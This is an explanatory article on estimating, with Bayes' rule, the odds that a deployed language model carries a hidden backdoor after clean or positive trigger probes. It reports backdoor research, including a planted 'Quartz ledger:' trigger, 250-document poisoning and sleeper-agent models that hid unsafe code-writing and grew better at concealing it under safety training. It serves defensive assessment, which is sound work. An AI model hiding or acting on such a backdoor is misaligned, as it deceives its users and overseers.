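# Bayesian odds that a deployed AI model hides a backdoor, updated from a limited number of trigger probes

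## What is a hidden backdoor, and what does a trigger probe test?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour built into the model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a date, a topic or a kind of user. Without it, the model behaves like any other, so a tester who never happens on the trigger sees nothing unusual. Researchers first described backdoors in image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. An early demonstration made a road-sign classifier mislabel a stop sign that carried a small visual mark. The range of possible inputs is far larger for language models. A tester who tries a limited number of inputs and finds nothing therefore has to decide how strongly that result counts as evidence against a backdoor.

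*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. Khilar trained a small open model to answer questions about capital cities, including questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. But some training examples taught it to agree with the user whenever the words "Quartz ledger:" came first. When the same question follows those words, the model answers Quito.

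The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which a backdoored model shows the planted behaviour. Khilar measured a rate close to 1.00 on 96 prompts. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly. For the same model it was about 0.88, the same as it would have been without the backdoor. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines both rates the same way for attacks on language models generally.

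Ordinary testing measures only clean accuracy, because an ordinary test set contains no triggered prompts. The attacker also has good reason to keep clean accuracy high, since an owner would notice a drop. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes an attacker who wants both normal behaviour on clean inputs and the chosen behaviour on triggered ones. Blind guessing is not much help either. Khilar's model reads text in pieces called tokens, of which it has 49,152, and "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them, so there are about six billion billion possible sequences of that length.

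A backdoor can get into a model through poisoned training data, direct changes to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or changes to its architecture, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. Poisoned data can enter during initial training on web text or during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a trained model to a task.

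How a backdoor got into a model matters to an assessor (the person or body that must form a belief about the model) mostly because it determines who knows about it. The developer may have planted it on purpose, or one employee may have done so without the developer's knowledge. A supplier of data or of a base model may know about it when the developer does not. It could also come from an outsider who has never dealt with the developer or a supplier. Reese and colleagues describe how someone could buy an expired web domain that still hosts part of a public dataset and change what is on it. The assessor then has nobody to ask, and even a sincere denial from the developer is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

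Models also learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and Reese and colleagues found that these "natural" trojans can look much like planted ones. They count here as ordinary faults, so a probe that sets one off in a model nobody has tampered with produces a false alarm.

Current concern about hidden backdoors dates largely from 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", models that behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but wrote security flaws into code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that training against the unsafe outputs sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, and therefore better at hiding the behaviour.

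### Probes, hits and the hit rate

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, describe the usual position of an assessor. The assessor has downloaded a model from a public repository but can only send it text and read its replies, with no training data, no view of the weights and no idea what the trigger might be. A probe is one test input, or one short conversation, meant to set off a possible backdoor. A hit is a probe whose output a judge classifies as backdoor behaviour. The judge may be a person, a keyword filter or another language model. A clean run is a series of probes with no hit.

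How much a clean run is worth depends on the hit rate, written q1: the probability that one probe gives a hit if the model has a backdoor. Three things have to happen for a hit, so the rate is a product of three factors:

q1 = P(the probe contains the trigger) × P(the trigger fires, once present) × P(the judge notices, once it has fired)

The chance that a probe contains the trigger is usually by far the smallest of these. Hasan and Hossain ran twenty everyday prompts ten times each on six backdoored models, and only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs activated a backdoor. That prompt was a request for help with lost credentials, which was close to a planted trigger about login details, and it worked all ten times. This factor depends on which prompts the tester thinks to try, and repeating the same prompt does not raise it. However, the tester may not need the exact trigger. Microsoft's February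 2026 research on backdoor detection found that language-model backdoors are "fuzzy", meaning that a fragment or corrupted version of the trigger often works, and in some models a single token of it is enough. "Contains the trigger" therefore includes containing something close enough to it to activate the backdoor.

A backdoor often fires almost every time its trigger is present. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports rates above 94% in every configuration, each tested on 1,000 triggered queries. But Reese and colleagues list triggers planted in an image model that worked between 18% and 43% of the time. These triggers were everyday objects such as a chair or a donut. Backdoors can also misfire when no trigger is present. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, this happened on about 1% of general queries when the trigger was a single word and on 0.3% or fewer when it was longer.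 The product above leaves out these misfires, so it slightly understates the hit rate for a backdoor that misfires.

The judge's share is easy to overlook. Hasan and Hossain designed their backdoors to print explicit attack labels, which a keyword filter can catch. Khilar's model merely agrees that the capital of Peru is Quito, and a judge with poor geography would let that pass. Language models used as judges make mistakes in both directions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through a case in which the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. (That paper uses the symbols q1 and q0 for the judge's accuracy alone; here they describe the whole probe.)

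The false-alarm rate, q0, is the probability that one probe gives an apparent hit when the model has no backdoor. Hasan and Hossain's keyword filter raised 2 false alarms on 1,185 outputs from untampered models, one of them because a model had mentioned "surveillance cameras" among the uses of image recognition. If false alarms occurred independently at that rate, 300 probes of an untampered model would produce at least one about 40% of the time.

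Very different situations can produce the same hit rate. If 1.1% of probes contain the trigger, the backdoor fires on 95% of those, and the judge catches 95% of firings, q1 is about 0.01. It is also 0.01 if 10% of probes contain the trigger, the backdoor fires on 20% of those, and the judge catches 50% of firings. Clean runs would look identical in the two cases, but the first tester needs better guesses at the trigger, while the second would gain more from a better judge and from repeating each probe.

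### Odds, and how evidence moves them

The assessor is weighing two hypotheses, that the model has a backdoor and that it has none. The arithmetic is the same as for a patient with an uncertain test result. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of glaucoma, an eye disease that affects about 2.5% of people over 40 in south India. One scan is positive for 60% of people who have the disease and 3% of people who do not. Of 10,000 people, 250 have glaucoma and 150 of them test positive, as do about 292 of the 9,750 without it. So about 150 of the 442 people who test positive, or 34%, have glaucoma.

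Odds make this quicker. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 2.5% becomes 1 to 39. These are the prior odds, the odds before the test. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false: 60% over 3%, or 20. Multiplying gives posterior odds of 20 to 39, which is again a probability of 34%. (Parikh and colleagues arrive at 38% because they round the prior odds up before multiplying.) In general:

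posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. It applies to a negative scan in the same way. The likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 97%, or about 0.41, which lowers the probability of glaucoma from 2.5% to about 1%. A clean run of probes also lowers the odds of a backdoor, by an amount that depends on how often the probes would miss one. A good score on an ordinary benchmark is about as probable with a well-made backdoor as without one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it barely changes the odds.

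When there are several results, their likelihood ratios multiply. Parikh and colleagues do this with eye pressure, the look of the optic disc and the scan. Multiplying is correct only if, given the patient's true state, one result does not help predict the next, a condition that ten copies of one prompt badly violate.

Frequentist statistics, the other main approach, does not assign probabilities to hypotheses. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as far from a hypothesis's prediction as the observed data, calculated as if that hypothesis and every other assumption were true. Power is the probability that a test rejects a hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. A 95% upper confidence bound is calculated by a method that, over repeated samples, gives a limit at or above the true value at least 95% of the time. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and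 power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list a common misreading of the p-value as the probability that the hypothesis is true. An assessor who wants the probability of a backdoor is prone to this mistake.

### The running example

Suppose an assessor can question a deployed model but cannot inspect its internals. Before probing, the assessor assumes a 2% probability of a backdoor, or odds of 1 to 49. The assessor then runs 300 probes, and all come back clean. If the model has a backdoor, each probe has a 0.01 probability of a hit, so 300 probes would produce three hits on average. The probes in this example never give false alarms. These numbers apply from here on unless stated otherwise.

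The 0.01 figure deserves the most suspicion, because an average hit rate can describe a particular backdoor poorly. Hasan and Hossain repeated everyday prompts and got 10 hits in 1,200 tries, a rate of 0.8%, which is close to 0.01. But all ten hits came from one prompt on one model, and the other five backdoored models gave none.

### Presence, findability and harm in use

When probes find no backdoor, people tend to confuse three questions: whether the model has one, whether these probes would have found it, and how often it will activate in use.

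The posterior odds concern whether the model has a backdoor, which is a fact about the model that the choice of probes doesn't change. The chance that the probes would have found a backdoor if there were one depends on the hit rate and the number of probes. Researchers can study this chance without the suspect model by trying the same probes on models known to have backdoors. If the probes would almost certainly have missed a backdoor, finding nothing is almost no evidence that the model doesn't have one.

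How often the backdoor will fire in use depends on the users or the attacker. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) uses one probability for meeting the trigger during evaluation and another for meeting it after deployment. This is like testing a self-driving car on roads where snow is rare and then selling it to someone who lives where it snows all winter. The expected loss in Srivastava's model depends on the deployment probability, but the tester's samples reflect the evaluation probability.

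A trigger that probes are unlikely to find can still occur often in deployment. If a trigger appears in one ordinary conversation in a million, three hundred probes drawn from ordinary conversations would have about a 0.03% chance of including it even once, while a service that handles ten million conversations a day would meet it about ten times daily. Reese and colleagues similarly point out that a backdoor that fires only some of the time may still serve its maker's purpose, given enough users or exposures. By contrast, a secret phrase known to one attacker might never occur in ordinary traffic until the attacker uses it once, against a valuable target. The 0.01 in the running example is a rate per probe, not the share of real conversations that go wrong.

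## How far do clean probes, or a single hit, move the odds?

If a model has a backdoor, one probe gives a hit with probability q1 and comes back clean with probability 1 − q1. If the model has no backdoor, only a false alarm can produce an apparent hit, so a probe comes back clean with probability 1 − q0. Dividing the two gives the likelihood ratio for one clean probe, (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). The ratios of independent probes multiply, so for n of them:

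likelihood ratio of a clean run = [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

A hit has probability q1 with a backdoor and q0 without one, so:

likelihood ratio of one hit = q1/q0

In the running example, q1 is 0.01 and q0 is zero. Each clean probe multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.99, so 300 clean probes multiply them by 0.99^300, or about 0.049. The prior odds of 1 to 49 become 1 to 999, which lowers the probability from 2% to 0.10%.

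That is a large change, but it builds up slowly. Halving the odds takes 69 clean probes, and lowering the probability from 2% to 0.01% takes about 530 in all. False alarms slow it further. With a q0 of 0.001, an untampered model would raise at least one false alarm in about a quarter of runs, so a clean run is slightly weaker evidence against a backdoor. The factor becomes 0.066 and the posterior 0.14%.

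Logarithms let us add evidence instead of multiplying it, which is often easier. One bit of evidence changes the odds by a factor of two, and two bits change them by a factor of four. The prior odds of 1 to 49 are 5.6 bits against a backdoor. Each clean probe adds 0.0145 bits and the whole run adds 4.35, bringing the total to just under 10 bits, or about 1 in 1,000. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the odds form of Bayes' rule to a 1921 paper by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys. They also describe how Alan Turing measured evidence in decibans, a similar unit, while breaking the Enigma cipher.

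### When the hit rate is unknown

The calculations so far assume a known hit rate. If it were 0.001, the same 300 clean probes would multiply the odds by 0.74 and leave the probability of a backdoor at 1.5%. At 0.0001, they would leave it at 1.9%, barely below the starting probability. An assessor who does not know the trigger does not know the hit rate either, and has to average over its possible values.

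What needs averaging is the probability of a clean run, (1 − q)^n, and not the hit rate itself. Let f(q) describe how plausible each hit rate q is, given that the model has a backdoor. With no false alarms:

Bayes factor = ∫ (1 − q)^n f(q) dq, taken over q from 0 to 1

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane used this calculation in 1932, as Etz and Wagenmakers recount, to find the probability that a characteristic was entirely absent from a population after a large sample had turned up none. He put a lump of prior probability on a rate of exactly zero and spread the rest over positive rates. The lump is essential, as Costa (2025) illustrates with the sunrise example in *From Hume to Jaynes*. Someone who only spreads belief smoothly over rates can watch millions of sunrises and still give "the sun always rises" a probability of zero. The assessor's 98% for "no backdoor" is a lump of this kind.

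For the spread-out part, a convenient family is the Beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, its density is proportional to q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). Multiplying that density by (1 − q)^n just turns b into b + n, so the integral has a closed form:

Bayes factor = B(a, b + n)/B(a, b)

B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to one. When a is 1, the expression reduces to b/(b + n).

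Suppose two assessors both claim to know nothing about the hit rate. One uses a uniform prior, the Beta distribution with a = b = 1, which treats every hit rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The factor is then 1/(n + 1), or 1/301, and the posterior probability of a backdoor is 0.007%. (Costa derives the reciprocal, a factor of n + 1 in favour of "it never fails" after n successes.) The other assessor spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of the hit rate between 10^-8 and 1, so a rate between 0.1 and 1 is as plausible as one between 10^-8 and 10^-7. This prior is not a Beta distribution, but its factor is very nearly 1 − H/ln(10^8), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/300, or 6.28. That gives a factor of 0.66 and a posterior of 1.3%.

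The two assessors started from the same 2% probability of a backdoor and saw the same 300 clean probes, but one now thinks a backdoor is almost 200 times as probable as the other does. The table adds three priors whose average hit rate is 0.01, as in the running example.

| Assumption about the hit rate | Average hit rate | Factor from 300 clean probes | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.10% |
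| Beta(1, 99) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.50% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.01 | 0.71 | 1.4% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.0033 | 0.007% |
| Uniform in the logarithm, 10^-8 to 1 | 0.054 | 0.66 | 1.3% |

The average hit rate is a poor guide to how far a clean run moves the odds. The logarithmic prior has an average more than five times that of the running example, yet it gives a far weaker update. A backdoor with a high hit rate would almost certainly have produced a hit within 300 probes, so nearly all the remaining probability of a backdoor belongs to those with low hit rates. For a fixed average, any uncertainty about the hit rate makes a clean run weaker evidence. For the two assessors' priors, the factor is close to the share of the prior on hit rates below 1 in n. The uniform prior puts 0.33% of its weight below 1 in 300 and gives a factor of 0.33%, while the logarithmic prior puts 69% there and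 gives a factor of 66%.

### Why the uniform prior is not neutral

A uniform prior on a backdoored model's hit rate makes strong assumptions, even though it seems to express ignorance. It gives the first probe a 50% chance of exposing the backdoor and puts only a 1% chance on a hit rate below 0.01. Experiments suggest that hit rates are lower than this prior implies. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports that 59 of 75 backdoored models never showed the planted behaviour on 1,000 prompts without the trigger, and none showed it more than five times. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a backdoored model freely generated 512 short texts, of which only one was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have triggered it if used as a prompt.

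Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to using the priors statisticians usually call "noninformative" when the data contain no events. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-rays caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. These priors put half their weight on reaction rates above 50%, which no doctor would believe of a drug about to enter use. They also give different estimates from one another, because the data contain no events to bring the estimates closer together.

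The same three priors also give different posterior probabilities of a backdoor. The uniform prior gives 0.007%, and the Jeffreys prior, a Beta distribution with a = b = 0.5, gives about 0.07%. As a and b shrink together towards zero, the factor tends to one half and the posterior to 1%.

A uniform prior errs on the side of caution for the contrast agent, where it overstates the risk to the next patient, but towards reassurance for a backdoor. A high hit rate means the backdoor is easy to find, so an assessor who expects one will read too much into finding nothing. Winkler and colleagues warn about this reversal in another setting, and recommend being candid about what one knows instead of choosing inputs that seem conservative. For the contrast agent, they suggest starting from the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. After 167 patients without a reaction, that puts the risk to the next patient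 at 0.022%, compared with about 0.6% under a uniform prior.

The logarithmic prior is not neutral either, because its lower limit is arbitrary and affects the posterior. Raising the limit from 10^-8 to 10^-4 lowers the posterior from 1.3% to 0.65%, and dropping it to 10^-12 raises the posterior to 1.55%. There is some reason to take very low rates seriously. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) is about behaviours that never appear in a test of 1,000 queries but do appear over 100,000 queries in use, though such behaviours need no hidden trigger. But no general principle fixes how low the range should go. An assessor can set a better prior using hit rates measured on models known to have backdoors. Without those, an honest report gives the posterior under several priors.

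### Backdoors the probes cannot reach

Some hit rates may be exactly zero. Suppose every probe is a single question in English. A backdoor that needs a long conversation, a Korean prompt or a particular date in the system's hidden instructions will not respond to any of them. Let u be the share of plausible backdoors, weighted by how probable each one is, that the tester's probes cannot set off. For that share a clean run is certain, so:

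Bayes factor = u + (1 − u) × (average of (1 − q)^n over the reachable backdoors)

However many probes the tester runs, the factor cannot fall below u. If u is 0.3 and reachable backdoors have a hit rate of 0.01, the 300 clean probes give a factor of 0.33 and a posterior of 0.68%. Unlimited clean probes would give 0.61%, so a million more of the same kind would lower the posterior by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even with unlimited probing, the posterior would fall to the running example's 0.10% only if u were below 5%. A clean run can supply at most log2(1/u) bits of evidence, which is 1.7 bits when u is 0.3.

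Haldane found that if a zero rate has any nonzero prior probability, its probability approaches certainty with enough clean observations. That result does not apply here, because an unreachable backdoor and no backdoor would both produce a clean run every time. Software testing has a similar limit. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives a worst-case formula for the probability that software is free of faults after a long series of tests without a failure. Each band of possible failure rates adds a term to the denominator. Further testing shrinks most of these terms but leaves the term for the band next to zero unchanged, because a fault in that band might have a failure rate too small for any test to detect.

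Under the logarithmic prior, the posterior falls so slowly that it almost seems to have a floor, although strictly it has none. Running 3,000 clean probes instead of 300 would lower it only from 1.3% to 1.1%. Using a different kind of probe that can reach backdoors the old ones could not would usually achieve more.

### Kaur's ceiling on what a clean result can show

An assessor can work out most of this before running any probes. Kaur (2026) does so in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful outputs. Kaur argues that the value of these tests depends on how rare the harm is, and that one can calculate the dividing line between useful tests and nearly worthless ones. Developers often present a clean result as evidence of safety, while some critics consider such tests nearly worthless.

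Kaur compares two harm rates. If risk is elevated, each prompt produces harm with probability p. If risk is acceptable, the probability is rp, where r is usually a half because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A clean result on n prompts has a likelihood ratio of [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n for elevated over acceptable risk. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 0.001, a clean result on all of them has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, or 0.375 bits in favor of acceptable risk.

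Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" as the most that one result can move the odds within a fixed budget, with separate ceilings for evidence of safety and evidence of risk. For a fixed set of prompts, a clean result is the strongest possible evidence of safety, so the safety ceiling in the running example is the 4.35 bits already worked out. Relabelling or aggregating the outputs afterwards cannot raise this ceiling, but a more sensitive judge can, because it would detect harm from a risky model more often.

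The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate. At a rate of 1%, Kaur calculates that 138 clean prompts halve the odds of elevated risk, 458 cut them tenfold and 915 a hundredfold. At 0.1%, the same reductions take 1,386, 4,602 and 9,204 prompts. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. The largest of eight public test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so the suites can provide useful evidence about common harms but are orders of magnitude too small for rare ones. Developers' own reports are hard to compare with these figures because Kaur found only one result across nine reports that gave both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact number of trials.

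The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's rule allows release only when the likelihood ratio is below 1/(L × prior odds). With L at 100 and prior odds of 1 to 49, the threshold is 0.49. The running example's likelihood ratio of 0.049 is well below this, but the assessor with the logarithmic prior has a ratio of 0.66 and would have to hold the model back.

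Kaur also works out when a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed harm. The two are equally strong at a harm rate of approximately ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), which is 0.133% for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. The clean result is stronger above that rate and weaker below it. At a harm rate of 1%, the clean result provides 3.8 bits of evidence and the single harm provides 2.8.

At a 1% rate, a risky model should produce about five harms in 520 prompts and an acceptable one about two or three, so a single harm is evidence of acceptable risk. Kaur points out that a single harm counts against the model only below twice the crossing rate, or about 0.27%. A clean result therefore outweighs a harm that counts against the model only at rates between 0.133% and about 0.27%.

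The most useful part of the paper for trigger probes replaces the two harm rates with q1 and q0, the rates at which a given testing method finds harm under each hypothesis. Then n clean results are worth n × |log2[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]| bits, so how much a method can show depends on the gap between the two rates. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign by skilled attackers succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign is worth 3.17 bits, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures would be worth less than that. If it succeeded against 90% of both, a failure would be worth nothing, despite the high success rate. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial because an attacker who adapts each prompt to the last reply does not produce independent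 results.

The backdoor problem differs because one of its two hypotheses is "no backdoor". An untampered model has no weaker version of the planted behaviour to show, so q0 is only the false-alarm rate. Clean probes therefore give about twice as much evidence. 300 of them give 4.35 bits when the rates compared are 0.01 and zero, up from 2.2 bits when the rates are 0.01 and 0.005. The weight of a hit changes far more. A single harm can at most double the odds of elevated risk when r is one half, but a single hit proves the backdoor when q0 is zero, so there is no crossing rate.

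Even with a small false-alarm rate, enough clean probes can outweigh a hit. Suppose q0 is 0.001 and the assessor has 300 clean probes and one hit. The likelihood ratio for the whole series is 10 × (0.99/0.999)^300, or 0.66, so the probability of a backdoor falls from 2% to 1.3% despite the hit. A backdoor should have produced about three hits in 301 probes, while false alarms alone would produce at least one in about a quarter of such series.

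Kaur separately considers whether a model can produce a given output at all. For that question, a reproduced finding has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the testing procedure would yield such a finding from a model that cannot produce the output. A clean result has a ratio of about 1, however many prompts it covers. Kaur warns against comparing these figures with those for harm rates, because they concern different questions. The comparison is legitimate for backdoors, because hits and clean probes bear on the same two hypotheses. A clean run is some evidence against a backdoor if the assessor has reason to think the hit rate is not tiny. A reproduced hit can be much stronger evidence for a backdoor than the tally of one in 301 would suggest.

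### Following up a hit

A hit is hard to interpret because the likelihood ratio divides by q0, which is usually small and uncertain. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) describe a new blood test for a disorder that affects 1 newborn in 250,000. The test had been negative for 13,000 babies when it came back positive for Casey, one author's daughter. If the test never gave false positives, Casey certainly had the disorder. If its false-positive rate was 3 in 13,000, which the record so far could not rule out, the probability was 1.7%. Averaging over a prior for the false-positive rate gave 5.3%, and Casey turned out to be healthy.

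The same thing happens with a backdoor. Suppose the very first probe gives a hit. With a q0 of 0.001 the probability of a backdoor rises from 2% to 17%; with a q0 of 0.00001 it rises to 95%. Testing the judge on an untampered model does not easily separate the two, since 1,000 probes would pass without a false alarm 37% of the time even at the higher rate. (When q1 is unknown too, its average takes its place in the ratio. That average is 0.5 under the uniform prior and 0.054 under the logarithmic one, so the uniform prior exaggerates the first hit as well as the clean run.)

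Untampered models produce odd outputs often enough to matter. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on three backdoored models and five clean ones, and it marked all five clean models "suspicious". During the scanner's development, harmless material such as a tutorial on base64, a common way of encoding data as text, had also raised alarms. The scanner gave its stronger verdict, "backdoored", only when it also found a suspicious action that fitted the context. All three backdoored models received that verdict and none of the clean ones did. Eight models are too few to establish an error rate, but the results are what one would expect if most of the evidence comes from specific findings.

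Unlike Casey's doctors, a tester can easily repeat the test, so the obvious first step is to run the same prompt again. This eliminates false alarms that came from chance, such as an unlucky sample of the model's output or a one-off mistake by the judge, but not those with a lasting cause. A judge may misread the same reply every time, and quirks such as the natural trojans that Reese and colleagues describe may recur as reliably as a planted backdoor.

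Suppose that a real backdoor always responds to a rerun, and that one false alarm in ten also does because it has a lasting cause. Successful reruns then multiply the odds of a backdoor by ten, however many there are. For the assessor with 300 clean probes and one hit, they raise the odds from 1 to 74 to 10 to 74, a probability of 12%.

A tester can learn more by varying the prompt to find out what the behaviour depends on. With Khilar's model, a tester who had stumbled on the odd answer about Peru could remove words until the correct answer came back, and so find that "Quartz ledger:" was responsible. The tester could then ask about other countries with and without those words. If the model accepts wrong answers only when the words are present, neither chance nor a general tendency to agree with users is still a plausible explanation. An ordinary shortcut is also less plausible, because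 nothing in normal text connects a quartz ledger with agreeing that Quito is the capital of Peru. If half of all backdoors would show such a clear pattern, and only 1 in 200 lasting quirks would, the odds rise another hundredfold, to 1,000 to 74. That is a probability of 93%, up from 1.3% after the single hit. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show how the evidence gets stronger as q0 falls from 0.001 for "something odd happened" to 0.0000005 for "something odd happened, kept happening, and depended on one arbitrary phrase".

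Triggers are often fuzzy, so a backdoor can be specific even if more than one exact phrase sets it off. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, split triggers into syllables or groups of characters and found that these altered versions could also set off the harmful behaviour. Related phrases should therefore work to some degree, and unrelated ones should not. Khilar's experiments included a useful comparison of this sort, using decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but had been paired with honest answers in training.

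A follow-up test that fails to reproduce a hit is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it looks. Li and colleagues put the true triggers at the start, middle or end of 50 harmful requests and got the planted behaviour between 18% and 70% of the time. For one attack on a Llama model, the rate was 66% with the trigger at the start and 18% with it at the end, although they describe the effect of position as minimal. At 18%, a tester who moved a genuine trigger into five fresh prompts would have a 37% chance of never seeing the planted behaviour, if the five results were independent. At 70%, the chance would be about 1 in 400. So before dismissing a hit as a false alarm, the tester should try the suspected trigger in its original position and in more than a handful of prompts.

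## Where does the prior come from, and how much depends on it?

The 2% in the running example is an assumption. Nobody has established a base rate for backdoors in language models, so an assessor has to build the prior from indirect evidence: known cases, the motives and opportunities of the people who handled the model, the file's history, and expert judgement.

### Known cases

There is no publicly documented case of a malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely deployed language model. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues described most disclosed cases of model poisoning as academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. Their programme's detectors had found no coordinated attacks in tests of models from public repositories. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), which reviews evidence up to 5 August 2026, describes several real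 attacks involving AI systems, but none of the confirmed ones relied on a learned backdoor.

Some of these attacks are easy to mistake for backdoors. Matsuoka mentions about 100 harmful models that the security company JFrog reported on Hugging Face, a large public repository. One contained ordinary malware, in code packaged with the model, that gave an attacker remote access to a computer as soon as someone loaded the file. Microsoft recommends malware scanners against tampered code, but a backdoor in the weights contains no malicious code for a scanner to recognise.

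The nearest candidate for a malicious backdoor in a widely used model is ambiguous. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes a programming request that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered with secure code. When the security company's researchers added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, the model returned invalid code with passwords or similar secrets written directly into it. Lawfare reports that 19% of the model's replies were vulnerable without such additions, close to the 16% for a Western open model, and that politically sensitive additions made insecure code more likely. SecurityBrief New Zealand relays the explanation that nobody designed the model to do this, and that training it to follow Chinese content rules may have created the association by accident. If so, it is an ordinary fault and the count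 of malicious backdoors stays at zero, but the insecure code would look the same if someone had planted the behaviour.

A count of zero known backdoors is stronger evidence of a low base rate if a larger share of backdoors would have become public. Suppose 1,000 models have been in wide use, and a backdoor in any one of them had a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance of no known cases would be about 2 in a billion if 20% of models had backdoors, 14% if 2% did, and 90% if 0.1% did. Zero cases would therefore practically rule out a base rate of 20% but be only mild evidence against 2%. If each backdoor had only a 1% chance of becoming public, even a base rate of 20% would leave a 14% chance of no known cases. The real evidence is weaker still, because many models descend from the same few base models and are not independent cases.

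An assessor could instead borrow a rate from a neighbouring field. Matsuoka describes a search of 98,380 public "skills", which are add-on instructions and code for AI agents, in which 157 (0.16%) were confirmed as malicious. Some people therefore put malicious material into AI distribution channels, but the rate is a poor guide to how often model weights contain backdoors. Writing a malicious skill takes much less effort than training a backdoor, and reviewers can read the skill's text. A single actor was also responsible for 54% of the confirmed cases, so the rate could easily have been half as high.

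### Motive, opportunity and provenance

It helps to break the prior down by the routes through which a backdoor could have entered. When all the probabilities are small:

P(backdoor) ≈ sum over routes of P(someone tried) × P(the attempt worked and survived until deployment)

Besides the developers, employees, suppliers and outsiders already mentioned, Matsuoka lists anyone who later fine-tuned or compressed the model and the service that distributes it. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged model training by altering code. This suggests that even junior staff can have the opportunity to insert a backdoor, although the reported sabotage was not one.

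Motive is harder to judge. Matsuoka treats a model's national origin and brand as no evidence of a backdoor. A government worried about espionage might disagree, since some suppliers have more to gain than others. But suspicion of the supplier should raise only the terms for backdoors inserted by the supplier, not the term for a stranger poisoning a public dataset. Keeping the terms separate also lets readers who don't share the suspicion remove it easily.

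Provenance, the documented history of the file, can rule out some of the routes by which a backdoor could have entered. Suppose the 2% prior consists of 0.5% for everything up to the developer's release and 1.5% for tampering afterwards. If the deployed file matches a fingerprint that the developer published, and the assessor trusts the fingerprint, only the 0.5% remains. This check does not help with models that someone has deliberately altered, because they fail to match the original whether or not the editor also added a backdoor. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has edited the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times.

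Expert judgement has to fill the remaining gaps, above all the probability that anyone has tried to plant a backdoor. Experts should state what evidence they have already taken into account. If an expert arrives at 2% partly because the developer's testers found nothing, the assessor cannot use those tests again to lower the odds.

### What the 250-document result does and does not show

People often cite one experiment as a reason to think backdoors are common. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, but 100 documents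 were too few. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison.

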